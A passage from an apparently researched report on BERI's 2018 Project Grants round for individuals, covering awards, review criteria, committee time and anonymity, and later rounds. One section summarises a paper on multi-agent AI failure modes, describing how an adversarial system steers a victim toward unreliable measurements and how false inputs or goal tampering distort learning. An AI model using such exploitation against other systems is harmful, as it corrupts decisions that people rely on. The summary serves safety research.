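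Raible replied on BERI's behalf that BERI was quite unlikely to ask for money back. It would choose people of integrity who would make an honest attempt, and it expected several projects to fail. It was also willing to make arrangements with nervous grantees, such as monthly or quarterly check-ins or an agreement at the start on what would count as "a strong effort".

The second part of the reply is more convincing than the first. BERI's good intentions would not help a grantee who had spent a year's salary on rent and then disagreed with BERI about how hard they had worked. A written standard would help, but Raible offered it only to people worried enough to ask. BERI could have put one in every grant agreement. It could also have paid large grants in instalments and stopped payment if a project went badly, which would have limited how much a grantee might have to repay.

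### The awards

BERI received 55 applications and made 18 grants, according to Grantable's *Project Grants Program*, a listing on a website that helps people find funding. The grants ranged from $1,900 to $150,000 and totaled $799,465, about 7% over the planned budget. The average was about $44,400.

The 18 grantees together received $535 less than BERI had given CFAR in January for its venue. If BERI paid all the grants before the end of the year, they made up about a fifth of its 2018 spending. Under BERI's formula, the largest grant, $150,000, required at least the equivalent of half a year of full-time work.

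Grantable, a second-hand source, inaccurately describes the program as open to organisations as well as individuals, although BERI's call was for individuals. The exact totals probably come from BERI's own account of the round.

The committee had three members. Grantable gives the criteria they used, which BERI did not intend as a complete list:

- the applicant's abilities and past achievements
- the quality of their past work and its similarity to the proposed project
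- the abilities of their references, and what those references recommended
- a record of commitment to "long-term futurist causes"
- the likely and potential impact of the project
- its cost-effectiveness
- its possible downsides
- its fit with the round
- what would happen if BERI did not fund it

The last of these is the "replaceability" test that Critch applied to requests from research groups. The first four are about the applicant and the people who vouched for them. That makes sense for grants with little supervision, since BERI was relying on the grantee's judgement. But a record of commitment and well-regarded references are easier for someone already in the field to get, so a capable newcomer who applied could still be at a disadvantage.

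The committee of anonymous reviewers contacted references, consulted advisors and asked some applicants for more information. Its recommendations then went to the First Grant Fund Committee and BERI's board for approval. The board, which Critch chaired, had the final say.

BERI admitted that its reference forms had been unclear and that it needed to improve several parts of the process. The original call made recommendations optional, but Grantable lists references as a requirement, so applicants may not have known how much the forms mattered. The committee also thought it might change its criteria in future.

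### Was 77 hours enough?

The committee spent about 77 person-hours on its review, or 1.4 hours per application. If all three members read every application, they spent an average of about 28 minutes each per application.

That is not much time to assess a research plan and the person behind it, but the average may understate the time spent on stronger applications. If the committee needed only half an hour of combined time to reject each of the 30 weakest applications, it would have had 62 hours for the other 25, or about two and a half hours each. A request for $1,900 also deserves less scrutiny than one for $150,000.

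The committee worked for 77 hours and recommended more than $10,000 in grants for each hour. Doubling that time would have cost around $5,600, less than 1% of the money awarded, even if BERI had paid reviewers the top salary rate for grantees, about $72 an hour, so the expense was a weak reason to stop there. A better reason would be that experienced reviewers were scarce and had more useful things to do.

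The Centre for Effective Altruism used substantially less staff time on its grants after it restricted who could apply. It had held an open round in 2017, but then sent application links only to some people whose judgement it trusted, according to its *EA Grants applications are now open*. It agreed to fund 22 grants for about $850,000, an average close to BERI's. The centre acknowledged that this approach made it less likely to find projects from outside its own networks, and that some good candidates may never have developed a proposal because they did not know money was available. BERI's public call avoided that problem, at least at the application stage.

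### The case for an anonymous committee

In a field this small, a reviewer would often know the applicants, or might later need their help or want a job with their employer. Anonymity made it easier for reviewers to write that a colleague's plan was poor. It also stopped applicants from lobbying the reviewers or blaming them for a rejection.

The drawback was that nobody outside BERI could check the reviewers for conflicts of interest. BERI's rules allowed two of the three to work for BERI, and any of them could have been a friend or colleague of someone they recommended. BERI may have handled such conflicts well, but unsuccessful applicants couldn't verify that.

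The Long-Term Future Fund, which had helped BERI get started, took a more open approach. In EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), its managers published their reasons for grants under their own names. Helen Toner, for instance, explained a $60,000 grant towards a staff member for HIPE, a group that helps British civil servants have more impact in their careers.

This approach has a drawback too, because named reviewers may soften what they write. The need for candour is a good reason to hide who held which opinion, but a much weaker reason to hide why a charity gave someone $150,000.

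### What the grants paid for

Grantable doesn't name the grantees, but it lists subjects and types of work. The subjects include AI policy, forecasts of AI progress, modelling uncertainty in AI, and platforms for predictions about existential risk. Another is "circling" (a group exercise in which people talk about what they notice and feel in the moment) for x-risk researchers. The subjects are specific enough that they probably describe the projects BERI funded. The types of work include research, conference attendance, training and computing resources.

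*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by David Manheim, may have been funded in this round. Manheim writes that the paper was "funded in large part by a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative" but does not name the grant program. BERI had listed a research paper as an example of a suitable project, and the date roughly fits. But the first version came out in October 2018, soon after BERI was due to notify the winners, so Manheim had probably done much of the work before any Project Grant arrived. A grant could have paid for later revisions, since Manheim was still working on the paper in March 2019.

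The paper is about what can go wrong when several AI systems with different goals interact. Each system relies on a simplified model of the world that cannot fully account for what the others will do. Manheim describes five kinds of failure: accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial optimisation, false or filtered inputs, and direct tampering with a system's goals or data.

In one model of adversarial optimisation, a "victim" system tries to maximise some quantity *x* but can see only a noisy measurement of it, *X*, and the amount of noise depends on another factor, *y*. An opponent trying to keep *x* low steers the victim towards cases where *y* is large, which makes the measurement unreliable. The victim picks the highest measurements it can find, but many of these are flukes, and the true values are lower. The opponent only needs to know what the victim measures and where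 the measurement is poor, so it doesn't have to break into the victim's software.

False inputs are easier to imagine. Someone can attack a rating system with fake reviews, or discourage the most dissatisfied customers from leaving real ones. Either tactic distorts what a system learns from the ratings.

Manheim also considered defences, including limiting how hard a system pursues its goal, for example by having it choose at random among its better options. This can stop the system from exploiting others by accident, but it does not protect the system from an opponent that tries to exploit it. Manheim expected such problems to get worse as developers deployed more complex systems, and argued for working on them early.

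The paper's argument rests on simple models and known examples, so it is better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they will. Anyone can read the paper and assess it, but it is harder to tell what difference BERI's money made. Manheim thanked Roman Yampolskiy, another AI safety researcher, for encouraging the work "despite setbacks", and might have finished the paper without a grant.

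### No second round by August 2019

BERI intended to run more rounds and also planned "Level-Up Grants", which would pay people to gain skills and knowledge in the hope that they would do valuable work later. Jameson Quinn looked into both in February, as described in *EA grants available (to individuals)* (2019). Quinn wanted between $10,000 and $100,000 for a short research project, well within the range of BERI's first awards. But applications were closed, and Quinn called the program "another dead end, at the moment".

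A commenter replied that a closed round only meant a longer wait, perhaps six to nine months. Quinn could wait about six months, but waiting longer would mean noticeable sacrifices. Occasional rounds suit people with a secure job and a project that can wait, but they are much less useful to someone who needs an income soon.

When BERI announced in August 2019 that it was handing over Tallinn's grants to organisations, it had not yet decided whether to ask him to fund another competition for individuals. It would continue to give individuals grants tied to its collaborations. The new Survival and Flourishing Fund could at first give money only to charities, so an independent researcher would have needed a charity to act as a sponsor.
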